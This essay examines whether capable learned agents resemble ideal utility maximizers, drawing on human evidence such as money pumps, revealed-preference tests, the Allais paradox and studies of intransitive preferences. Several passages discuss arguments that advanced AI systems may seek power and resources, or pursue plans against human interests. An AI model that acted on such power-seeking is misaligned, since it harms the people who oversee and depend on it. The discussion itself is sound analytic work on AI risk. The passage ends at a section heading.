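# What humans show about whether capable learned agents resemble ideal maximizers

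## What is an ideal maximizer, and why are humans brought into the argument?

An ideal maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility under one fixed utility function. Economists and decision theorists use the idea to model rational choice. Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed it to model very capable machines, and some of the best-known arguments for alarm rest on it. A machine that always served one set of preferences would have reason to gather power and resources, since these help with almost any goal (the thesis of instrumental convergence). If its preferences differed even a little from what people want, the results could be disastrous.

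Both sides of this debate use humans as evidence. People learn a great deal and have used that knowledge to build cities and develop sciences, yet their choices are often inconsistent and their aims change over a lifetime. This suggests that an agent can be very capable without being a maximizer. But people also pursue wealth and public office, and some carry out plans lasting decades, so perhaps an agent can also behave in the ways that make AI worrying without being a maximizer.

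### Preferences, utility and expected utility

An agent prefers oranges to apples, roughly, if it takes the orange when both are on offer and nothing else is at stake. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gives an example in which an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. These numbers only record rates of exchange, so someone with these values would give up to two apples for an orange. Multiplying every number by 9.2 would lead to the same choices, so utility is not some further good that the agent wants besides fruit. The theory also doesn't settle what an agent should value. A person may rank plums above oranges, or a stranger's happiness above their own.

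Most choices have uncertain results, and this is where expected utility comes in. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defines the procedure: give each possible outcome a value, give each outcome a probability for every available action, then choose the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. In symbols, the expected utility of an action a is

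EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes o that might follow.

Suppose someone with Yudkowsky's fruit values has an apple and can swap it for a coin toss that gives an orange on heads and a plum on tails. The toss is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.25 and the apple is worth 1, so a maximizer swaps, even though half the time it will get a plum, which is worth less than the apple. If the chance of an orange were only one in four, the gamble would be worth ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.5 = 0.875, and a maximizer would keep the apple.

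### The money pump

Some preferences fit no utility function. Suppose Anna prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple (the fruit are borrowed from AI Impacts). A utility function would have to give the apple a higher number than the pear, the pear a higher number than the quince, and the quince a higher number than the apple, so the apple's number would have to be higher than itself.

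The usual objection to Anna's preferences, apart from their failure to fit the mathematics, is that they cost her money. If she prefers one fruit to another, she will pay a small fee, say one cent, to swap. She starts with an apple and $10.00, and a trader makes her three offers.

| Anna gives up | Anna receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| apple and 1 cent | quince | $9.99 |
| quince and 1 cent | pear | $9.98 |
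| pear and 1 cent | apple | $9.97 |

Anna accepted every trade gladly, and she now has the apple she started with and three cents less. The trader can repeat the trades, and after 333 rounds Anna has the apple and one cent. A series of trades like this is called a money pump. The agent finds each trade acceptable but ends up with less of what it values and nothing in return.

Philosophers take the argument seriously as a test of rationality. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) presents it as a way to show that preferences that run in a circle are irrational. The book's opening story also suggests how a sensible person might come to have such preferences. In 1955, a candidate for a full professorship at $5,000 slips the dean $20 to get an assistant professorship at $6,000 instead, because it pays a lot more. With a third contract also on offer, the candidate's preferences could form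 a circle, because the candidate goes by rank when the gap in pay is small and by pay when it is large.

An agent whose choices are inconsistent can lose out even when nobody is exploiting it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. A dialysis machine would save three lives for $100,000, and a liver transplant would save one life for $1 million. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could reverse the two decisions, save two more lives and have $900,000 left. To rule out any such improvement, he must spend as though a life had the same price in every decision (setting aside options too big for his remaining budget). An observer could work out that price from what he buys and refuses, even if Robert has no price in mind or finds the idea offensive.

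The argument about AI takes this further. It holds that an agent whose choices do not fit a utility function is open to losses that bring it no benefit. A very capable agent would notice and avoid such losses, so the argument concludes that very capable agents will come to look like maximizers of expected utility. Yudkowsky's statement is more guarded than the versions that often circulate. He says that in complicated problems perfect consistency takes too much computation even for a powerful machine, but that the machine will look consistent to humans if they cannot spot its mistakes. The argument also assumes that the agent has a preference, or a settled indifference, between any two options, and some philosophers doubt that rationality requires this.

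### Any behaviour maximizes something

People often pay to end up where they started without being cheated. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions a traveller who pays to get to Paris and then pays to get back. The airline has not money-pumped her, because being at home after a few days in Paris is a different outcome from never having left. Anna could similarly say that she wanted an afternoon of swapping fruit and thought it was well worth three cents.

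Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, built a general objection on this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). An agent's policy is the rule that fixes which action it takes after any given history of the world. For any policy, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent following that policy gets the highest possible score at every step, so it maximizes U perfectly, whatever its policy is. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer in this sense, and so is an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with the letter A. Nobody can exploit either of them, and it is hard to say what exploiting them would mean.

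The construction works because it counts entire histories as outcomes, so any course of action can be ranked highest. If outcomes were snapshots of the world at a moment, Anna's trading would be a loss, since she ends up with the same apple and less money. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system will care only about snapshots, which leave out much that people care about, such as whether someone has kept a promise.

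Shah argues that intelligence by itself does not imply goals, because a machine could in principle predict the world superbly and never let its predictions affect what it does. He does not deny that engineers are likely to build machines with goals, and he agrees wholeheartedly that nobody would build the twitching robot, but both points concern what engineers would choose to build.

Shah's argument seems logically right. Fernandez (2019), replying in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that it is technically sound but thinks it misses something. Even so, unless someone specifies which utility functions count, "capable agents will be maximizers" is true of every agent and therefore useless as a forecast.

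That line is hard to draw. *What do people mean when they say that something will become more...*, a short online essay, considers several criteria. Favouring simple utility functions is not enough on its own, because a person who wants valuable coins is no more or less of a maximizer than one who wants large coins. Counting the money an agent loses through inconsistency also fails, because someone defending the agent can describe any loss as the price of satisfying a preference. Requiring preferences to stay the same over time helps, but a chess program with a fixed favourite move for each position would pass that test without anything like a wish to win. The essay settles on stability over time combined with robustness, meaning that preferences do not flip with tiny changes in circumstances. The discussion beneath it adds that the preferences should concern some future state of the world.

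Grace instead considers the mechanism that produces the agent's behaviour. She describes a software assistant that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one at $7 for the morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the assistant enjoys agreeing with salespeople. But if the mechanism does favour money and gym access, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then the assistant has wasted money by its own standards, whatever utility function an observer fits to its choices. Grace thinks such waste creates some pressure towards consistency. She also objects to treating the matter as one of logical proof, because an argument can be informative if it makes some behaviour more likely, even if it rules none out.

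Fernandez's test, which seems to be the most useful of the additions, is whether treating the agent as a maximizer helps to predict it. A spectator who treats a strong chess program as trying to win can predict that it will beat a beginner, even if they cannot foresee any of its moves. Treating the twitching robot as a maximizer doesn't help to predict it, because nobody can write down its utility function without already knowing every twitch.

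These additions make the claim falsifiable. The claim is now that a fairly short utility function, fixed over time and defined over future states of the world, will predict most of what a highly capable agent does.

### Three things called coherence

Writers on AI call closeness to this ideal "coherence", and they use the word for at least three properties. Choice consistency, which Anna lacks, is the degree to which a set of choices could all have come from maximizing one utility function. Unity of purpose is the degree to which an agent's activities all serve the same goal. Long-range competence is the ability to complete a long task or plan, whatever the agent's other aims.

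A small survey shows how easily people confuse these. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, asked eleven fellow scientists to rank 60 animals, people, organizations and machine learning models, five by intelligence and six by coherence. Within each category, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the question about coherence combined how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a "hot mess" of self-undermining behaviour. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed greatly about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suspects that they understood the coherence question in different ways, and the survey mostly measures how eleven scientists use a vague word.

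A comment under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of later research on the same theme, distinguishes two kinds of coherence. "Relative coherence" is how well an agent orchestrates its parts, compared with what small rearrangements could achieve, and "absolute coherence" is the ability to put many things together at all. The commenter's example is Google, which is probably less well orchestrated now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but is far more capable. Relative coherence includes both choice consistency and unity of purpose, which are also worth distinguishing.

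One life is enough to show the differences. As an infant, Marta has perhaps five things she can do, and nearly all of them serve to get her fed when she is hungry and asleep when she is tired. Her unity of purpose will never be so high again, and she could not carry out a plan lasting ten minutes. At twenty she works through a mathematics textbook and learns to solve its problems without seeing what they have to do with anything else she knows. She also takes up acrobatics. She can do more than she could before, and her activities have less to do with one another. (The infant, the textbook and the acrobatics all come from the same comment, whose author offers them as autobiography.)

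Marta is a forty-year-old engineer who spends eleven years getting a bridge built, which shows long-range competence. She is also bringing up two children and singing in a choir, and no single goal lies behind all three. Her choices could still be perfectly consistent if she always traded time on one against time on another at steady rates, because a utility function can include any number of goals. But they are not consistent, since she will drive across town to save $10 on a lamp but not to save $10 on a washing machine. This doesn't stop her from getting the bridge built. In the last months before it opens she thinks about nothing else, so she is nearly as single-minded as an infant. Even then her choices are inconsistent. When a colleague shows her three railings, two at a time, she picks steel over wood, wood over glass and glass over steel.

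### Two arguments from humans

People are an obvious test case because they are general-purpose learners whose behavior has been recorded for thousands of years. A newer reason to look at them is that language models begin by learning from human writing. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), in passages that Lockwood quotes, that models take on a wide range of humanlike motivations from that writing. He argues that later training selects among these motivations more than it gives the model a new goal.

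The argument from human inconsistency runs as follows.

1. Humans are highly capable, and they owe much of their capability to learning.
2. Humans are not ideal maximizers.
3. So a learner can be highly capable without being an ideal maximizer.
4. What holds for humans in this respect also holds for trained AI systems, including systems more capable than any human.
5. So highly capable AI systems need not be ideal maximizers.

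Sohl-Dickstein writes that people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, sabotage themselves, pursue conflicting goals and change those goals as they go. He proposes that greater intelligence generally brings less coherence. DragonGod's pseudonymous essay *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) likewise holds that unchanging final goals are the wrong frame for any generally intelligent system, whether human, animal or future AI.

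The move from premises 1 and 2 to step 3 needs only one example, and humans are one. The argument depends on premise 4. Someone who believes the maximizer model can grant everything before it and reply that people fall into money pumps because they aren't capable enough to see them, as one would expect under the model for agents of intermediate capability. Sohl-Dickstein allows for something similar, that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent.

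The argument from human ambition starts from the same fact about people and goes elsewhere.

1. Humans are not ideal maximizers.
2. Humans seek power and resources, and they carry out plans lasting decades.
3. So an agent can do these things without being an ideal maximizer.
4. The causes that lead humans to do them would also be at work in highly capable AI systems.
5. So highly capable AI systems may do these things even if they are not ideal maximizers.

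*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) mainly lists weaknesses in the case for alarm, but it also supplies much of the material here. Grace points out that no physical system could do all the computing that true maximizing requires. Anything that pushes towards goals in the real world is therefore at best what she calls a pseudo-agent, somewhere on a spectrum that begins with the thermostat. She writes that humans may not be very far along this spectrum, but that they seem "enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming".

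Here too the weight falls on premise 4. If people want power because it helps with nearly anything they might want, the same should go for a machine with aims of its own. If they want it because evolution gave social primates a taste for rank, a machine without that ancestry might have no such taste. (It might also pick one up from human writing, which is why Amodei's point matters.)

The two arguments are compatible. One concludes that capability does not require maximizing, and the other that the worrying conduct does not require it. Someone who accepts both expects that advanced AI will not be an ideal maximizer, but takes little comfort from that. They conflict only when someone adds to the argument from inconsistency the claim that agents which are not maximizers are comparatively safe, as Sohl-Dickstein does. He expects the failures of incoherent AI to resemble industrial accidents,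 and he concludes that people should worry less about machines that pursue the wrong goal to the point of catastrophe.

But he also gives the reason to doubt the addition. He suggests that the capability an agent can apply to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If total capability grows from 10 units to 100 while the fraction falls from 80 per cent to 30, the effective capability still rises from 8 units to 30. The comment that described the infant and the acrobatics gives an example with animals, in which a nematode worm may well be more coherent than a human, yet a young civilization of orcas would be far better off living near nematodes than near humans.

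Departures from maximizing can matter for safety, as Grace explains. A true maximizer of some outcome takes every worthwhile opportunity to bring it about, while a pseudo-agent may push towards the outcome in many circumstances but pass over any particular opportunity, including a drastic one. She imagines AI systems that plan, forecast and work to make Walmart profitable, but never consider manipulating everybody's brains to do it, because their makers didn't design that kind of behaviour into them. The definitions can't settle whether such restraint is typical of capable agents or just one way they could turn out.

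Observations of people can help to settle whether capable learned agents resemble ideal maximizers only where the rival views predict different observations. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true by its probability if a rival is true. Multiplying the old odds between the two hypotheses by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose someone gives even odds to "capability brings agents close to maximizing" and its denial, and thinks that human inconsistency had a probability of 0.3 on the former view and 0.6 on the latter. The ratio is 0.5, so the odds go from 1:1 to 1:2. Now suppose the view is instead that agents become maximizers only at levels of ability far above the human level. Human inconsistency is then about as likely on that view as on its denial, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Human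 ambition raises the same difficulty. People will almost certainly seek power if it is useful to any capable agent, or if evolution gave them a taste for rank, so the bare fact that they seek it cannot favour either explanation over the other. Evidence about whether people still want power once it is no longer useful to them would be more informative.

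## How far do people's choices depart from maximizing a utility function?

Both arguments from humans rely on the premise that people are not ideal maximizers. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it could mean that people follow a utility function and occasionally make mistakes, or that no utility function comes close to describing them. Someone who believes in the maximizer model can easily accept the first. Economists can measure the size of the departure, starting from what people buy.

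### From purchases to a utility function

Suppose a man makes two trips to buy coffee and tea, and the prices change in between.

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | 4 coffee + 2 tea would cost | 2 coffee + 4 tea would cost | He buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | $2 | $1 | $10 | $8 | 4 coffee + 2 tea |
| Second trip | $1 | $2 | $8 | $10 | 2 coffee + 4 tea |

If he always likes more coffee and more tea, no utility function can explain both trips. On the first, he could have bought two coffees and four teas for $8 and a third coffee with the remaining $2. He chose four coffees and two teas instead, so he must rank that bundle at least as high as three coffees and four teas, and therefore above two coffees and four teas. The same reasoning about the second trip gives the opposite ranking.

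The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this check to any number of purchases. Write pᵢ for the prices on occasion i, xᵢ for the bundle the person bought, and pᵢ·xᵢ for what it cost. The bundle xᵢ is "directly revealed preferred" to xⱼ if

pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ,

which means that the buyer could have afforded xⱼ and took xᵢ. It is "revealed preferred" to xⱼ if a chain of such comparisons leads from one to the other. GARP then requires that

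if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, then pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ.

The condition requires that whenever a buyer chose the lower-ranked of two bundles, the higher-ranked one cost at least as much at the time. Otherwise the buyer passed up a better bundle that was also cheaper. The coffee drinker violates this condition because his first purchase is revealed preferred to his second, yet on the second trip he paid $10 when the first bundle would have cost $8.

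In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this check is all that is needed. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function u such that, on every occasion i,

u(xᵢ) ≥ u(x) for every bundle x with pᵢ·x ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ.

(Roughly, "increasing" means that more is better, and "concave" means that averages are at least as good as extremes.) So the purchases pass if and only if at least one well-behaved utility function explains all of them.

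Shah's objection that any behaviour maximizes something doesn't apply here. Afriat's utility function has to depend only on the amounts of coffee and tea, and more has to be better, so people can fail the test. But GARP doesn't restrict how much people like one drink relative to the other, so someone who spends every cent on tea passes.

### A score for inconsistency

GARP is pass or fail, and one careless purchase is enough to fail. Afriat later proposed a graded version, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). Take a number e between 0 and 1 and count xᵢ as directly revealed preferred to xⱼ only if

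e × pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ.

With e at 1, this is the ordinary definition. As e falls, the analyst ignores comparisons in which the rejected bundle was only slightly cheaper, and contradictions disappear. The CCEI is the largest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. For the coffee drinker, setting e to 0.9 shrinks each $10 budget to $9, which still exceeds the other bundle's $8 price, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the budget equals that price and the contradiction disappears, so his CCEI is 0.8. A score of 0.95 would mean that some utility function ranks every bundle he bought at least as high as any bundle more than 5 per cent cheaper.

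A trader can also profit from his inconsistency by buying four coffees and two teas for $8 at the second trip's prices and selling them to him for $10 at the first trip's prices. The trader can do the reverse with the other bundle and make another $2, for a total of $4 out of the $20 that the man spends. If the man had bought each bundle on the other trip, he would have kept the $4 and come home with the same six coffees and six teas.

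### What 1,182 Dutch adults did

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a person split points between a blue account and a red one by picking a position on a line on a graph. In the instructions, for example, one line offered both 20 blue and 41 red points, and 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. The slope of the line set how many red points a person gave up for one more blue point, as a pair of prices would, and it changed from round to round. The computer then selected one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it paid out one round, chosen at random, at four points to the euro.

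The average CCEI was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a person's contradictions. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 subjects who chose at random, and these averaged 0.659. The real subjects' average was therefore about 65 per cent of the way from random choice to perfect consistency. Individual scores varied widely. Of the real subjects, 269 (22.8 per cent) had no violations, while every simulated subject had at least one. A score above 0.95 is a common though arbitrary threshold for counting someone as close enough to a maximizer, and 534 real subjects met it. But a tenth scored 0.676 or less, which is close to the average for random choice.

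The CCEI depends on a person's worst contradictions, so one serious error can greatly lower the score of someone whose other choices are consistent. Another measure, the largest number of a person's choices that are consistent with one another, averaged about 22 of the 25.

| Group | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|
| Simulated random choice | 0.659 |
| All Dutch adults | 0.881 |
| Aged 16–34 | 0.920 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.843 |
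| Low education | 0.863 |
| High education | 0.899 |
| Students and staff at Berkeley | 0.954 |

The Berkeley figure comes from an earlier laboratory experiment in which 93 people made 50 such choices. They were still more consistent, even though making more choices gives more chances for a contradiction. Much experimental work on human rationality uses students, so it may make people in general look more consistent than they are.

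Choi and colleagues also compared the wealth of households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, using the consistency score of the person most involved in each household's finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. Controlling for past income or attitudes to risk barely changed the estimate. They conclude that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that also matters outside it. That seems plausible, but the main estimate comes from only 517 households, and when they measured wealth in euros instead of logarithms, the link fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The correlation could also arise because some third trait, such as general carefulness, helps people both to save and to choose consistently in the experiment.

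These scores are in one respect too kind. Suppose the line runs from 100 blue points to 50 red ones, so that a red point costs as much as two blue points. Someone who takes 20 blue and 40 red will get 20 or 40 with equal chances. They could have taken 40 blue and 30 red, which gives 40 or 30. Nobody who likes money should prefer the first, whatever they think about risk, yet a person can make such choices all day and satisfy GARP. (Someone who puts everything in the red account every time has a CCEI of exactly 1.)

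To catch these mistakes, Choi and colleagues added to each person's record a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts swapped. The accounts are equally likely to pay, so a sensible person should not care which is which, and any choice that puts fewer points in the cheaper account is inconsistent with its mirror image. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733 on the doubled record. The new score cannot be compared with 0.659, because random choices would also score lower on a doubled record, but the drop is large, and it means that many people whose choices were consistent were regularly giving up money.

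### From the experiment to the supermarket

If consistency were a general trait, people who scored well with coloured accounts should also score well with groceries. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* A supermarket chain in southern China gave them purchase records for frequent customers, and 1,055 of these customers came to a nearby store to make 22 choices much like the Dutch ones. For the groceries, they treated each month's meat and vegetables as one purchase and followed every customer for 24 months.

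The average CCEI was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, and the correlation between a person's two scores was close to zero. Three other measures of consistency gave the same result. In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. Their consistency scores on these tasks had correlations of 0.25 to 0.41. In the supermarket, however, a customer's consistency in one pair of food categories was at most weakly correlated with her consistency in another pair (−0.05 to 0.17), and consistency in one pair of years predicted consistency in another pair only slightly better.

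The two similar averages don't mean the same thing. A shopper who spends about half her food budget on meat every month will score close to 1 even if her small changes from month to month have nothing to do with prices. Chen and colleagues tested for this by shuffling each person's spending shares among the months or rounds 10,000 times. They counted someone as an approximate maximizer if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled records scored higher than the real one. By this standard, 77 per cent of people were approximate maximizers in the experiment and 23 per cent were in the supermarket.

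Some of this is surely due to the test rather than the shoppers. A family that eats more stew in winter, or has relatives to stay in March, can look inconsistent to an economist who sees only quantities and prices. Chen and colleagues found that season, time of day and discounts all affected the supermarket scores. Correlations within the supermarket data also rose when they made stronger assumptions about the form of people's preferences, so the low figures partly reflect a crude measure. They suggest that consistency is a set of skills, as many psychologists now think intelligence is. This is compatible with the Dutch result on wealth if performance in the experiment depends on cognitive ability, which Chen and colleagues found to affect the experimental scores, while grocery shopping depends more on habit and circumstance.

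A high score also doesn't show that a person weighed the options, since somebody who splits the points equally every time gets a perfect CCEI. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people whose choices fitted a utility function were often following simple rules that happened to produce such choices. Grace's point about mechanisms applies here, since two people with identical scores may reach their choices by quite different processes and may behave differently when the problem changes.

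### Expected utility and the Allais paradox

Someone who never violates GARP may still not be an ideal maximizer, because that requires maximizing *expected* utility. In the Dutch experiment, GARP allows any increasing function of the blue and red points. Expected utility theory allows only functions of the form ½u(blue) + ½u(red), since each account pays half the time. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, devised a measure of how far choices depart from expected utility theory and applied it to three large experiments. Many subjects' choices were consistent with maximizing some utility function but not with maximizing expected utility.

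The best-known example of such a failure is the paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In it, you will draw one of 100 numbered lottery tickets, and you choose first between options A and B, then between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
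| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and then D, because the chances of winning are small either way and $5 million is much more. Write U(5), U(1) and U(0) for the utilities of the three prizes. Choosing A over B means

U(1) > 0.10 × U(5) + 0.89 × U(1) + 0.01 × U(0).

Taking 0.89 × U(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 × U(1) > 0.10 × U(5) + 0.01 × U(0).

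Choosing D over C requires the reverse, so no utilities for the three prizes allow both choices. The table shows why. A matches B on tickets 12 to 100, and C matches D on those tickets, so the two decisions are identical apart from the last column.

People who choose A and D often defend their choices. They say that drawing ticket 1 under B would be unbearable, because they would know they had given up a certain fortune. Expected utility theory can accommodate this by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". But then, as with Shah's construction, the theory no longer rules out very much.

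It is less clear how much of the paradox reflects a settled attitude. Chen and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that such choices may partly come from noise, or from trouble thinking through what happens under each possible draw. That would weaken the case for a rival theory in which people place a special value on certainty, but it would do little to support the view that people maximize utility, since an ideal maximizer doesn't make noisy choices.

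### Rankings that depend on the question

The Allais choices answer the same kind of question twice, whereas preference reversals appear when the kind of question changes. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described these reversals in the early 1970s, using pairs of bets like the ones in this invented example. Ines can choose between a safe bet, with a 90 per cent chance of $10, and a long shot, with a 10 per cent chance of $95. She takes the safe bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each one, she says $8.50 for the safe bet and $12 for the long shot.

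Ines puts a higher price on the long shot but chooses the safe bet over it. If she will buy as well as sell at about the prices she names, a trader can use her as a money pump. She starts with the long shot and swaps it for the safe bet, which she prefers. The trader buys the safe bet from her for $8.60, which is more than she asked, and sells her the long shot for $11.90, which is less than she thinks it is worth. She now has the long shot again and has lost $3.30.

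A common explanation is that asking people for a price makes them think about the dollar amounts, whereas asking them to choose makes them think about the chance of winning. On this view, Ines works out an answer when asked, and how she does so depends on the question. She has no ranking of the two bets that she consults in both cases.

A change of wording is sometimes enough to reverse people's choices. Tversky and his colleague Daniel Kahneman described two programmes for fighting a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Most people prefer the first. But when the same programmes are described as "400 people will die" and "a two-in-three chance that 600 people will die", most people prefer the second. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Because the outcomes are the same in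 both descriptions, no utility function over outcomes can explain the switch.

### Do preferences run in circles?

Anna, whose preferences among fruits are circular, is an invented example. Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years over whether real people have preferences like hers. The question matters because nearly every theory of choice, including most that try to describe human error, assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

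In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to show that people break this rule in a predictable way. He used five lotteries, listed here with the inflation-adjusted prizes from a later replication.

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $28.00 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $26.60 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $25.20 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $22.40 |

In a series of lotteries from a to e, each offers a slightly better chance of winning and a smaller prize than the one before. A person may ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring lotteries and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the difference in chances between a and e is too big to ignore, so the same person chooses e over a. Gustafsson describes a candidate for a professorship who treats rank and pay in much the same way.

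*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes Tversky's experiment. He screened 18 students and kept the eight whose first answers suggested this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times from each possible pair of lotteries. People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Tversky counted a student as preferring one lottery to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By his statistical test, five of the eight had circular preferences.

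*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that this way of counting is mistaken. In its example, Jim lets his adviser pick where they meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. By Tversky's standard her preferences are circular. But she always picks the place nearer to her classroom, and she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and the cycle appears only when her choices are added up across days.

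So they test for something else, namely whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings that varies from one moment to the next. If P(x,y) is the probability of choosing x over y, such a mixture implies that

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

for any three options. The reason is that whenever a ranking puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z, so P(x,z) can't be smaller than the overlap between the other two. Jim's adviser just passes, with ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Another adviser, who picks the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop only 70 per cent of the time, fails with 1.1. That adviser would look fine to Tversky.

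When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data with this test, only one of the eight students clearly failed. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding a second set of cash lotteries and a third set with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. One student failed on both cash sets, and there were no other failures. They conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences. They think that what people want really does vary, and their model doesn't allow for mistakes in reporting it.

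The test treats every answer as a fresh draw from a mixture of transitive rankings. Birnbaum (2011) disputes this method in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* and contrasts it with another. Ranyard and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that data compatible with transitive preferences can fit an intransitive model even better. They therefore compared both kinds of model on Tversky's data and four replications. For 27 of the 90 people with usable data, the best-supported model was one that no mixture of transitive rankings can reproduce. Some of the 90 had been screened in a way similar to Tversky's, which inflates the figure. In the three studies without such screening, the count was 20 of 77, or about a quarter, ranging from one of 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' replication to 11 of 30 people in another study.

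On this evidence, a substantial minority of people have circular preferences over lotteries that Tversky designed to produce them, but most people don't, even over those lotteries. The effect he found is less common than its reputation suggests.

Still, this defence of transitivity gives up the maximizer model's single fixed utility function, because on Regenwetter and colleagues' account people have many rankings and move among them. Jim's adviser still fits the model, since one function that includes walking distance explains all her choices. A similar explanation is harder to find for a student in a laboratory who takes lottery b over lottery c eleven times out of twenty. Someone whose tastes flip for no reason can also lose money without ever having a circular preference. For example, she might pay a cent to swap b for c, and later, when her mood has changed, pay another cent to swap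 back.

### What the departures have in common

People come closest to maximizing when they face one kind of problem, presented in one way, in a single sitting. In that setting a utility function passes Fernandez's test, because it helps to predict what someone will do next. The same function fits less well when the problem, the presentation or the occasion changes. Ines's choices do not predict her prices, and a student's answer this week is an uncertain guide to next week's. The fit can be poor even across decisions that look very similar. Chen and colleagues mention a study of the deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays) people chose in car and home insurance, which rejected the idea that each person had one attitude to risk across all these choices.

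Preference reversals and framing effects are harder to reconcile with the maximizer model than the Dutch scores are. A defender of the model can read the Dutch scores as showing that people nearly maximize but make some arithmetic errors, and an arithmetic error is a failed attempt to follow a ranking one already has. Ines's two answers are a reason to doubt that she has a ranking before somebody asks her to choose. If she doesn't, better calculation wouldn't be enough to make her more consistent, because she would also have to decide which answer to keep.

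## Do ability, reflection or losses make people more consistent?

A believer in the maximizer model can accept all of this and reply that people are still moving toward consistency. Grace describes how waste could drive that change. An agent that wastes money by its own standards, like her software assistant with the gym memberships, has a reason to change its preferences. The agent may correct itself, the process that produces it may favour versions that waste less, or it may lose out to less wasteful agents.

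Grace also guesses that a creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, depending on the moment, will probably settle on about twelve once it corrects its inconsistency. It is much less likely to end up wanting to ride a dolphin, or wanting some exact sequence of purchases for its own sake, although either would make it just as consistent. If she is right, a reformed agent pursues roughly what it pursued before and gets more of it, like a company that stops rotating among three chief executives with different plans. Shah's twitching robot would then be a logically possible but unlikely outcome.

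She doesn't claim that the pressure is strong. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and some pressures may even favour apparent inconsistency, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal. She also leaves open whether an inconsistent creature should want to reform by its own standards. For example, Anna, who has circular tastes in fruit, loses three cents over the whole round of trades, but by her own preferences she gains from each trade. Those preferences alone don't settle whether she should judge the trades together or one at a time.

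Still, the argument gives us reason to expect people to be more consistent when they can see that they lose something by being inconsistent, when someone explains the problem to them, and when they are better at working such problems out.

### When inconsistency costs money

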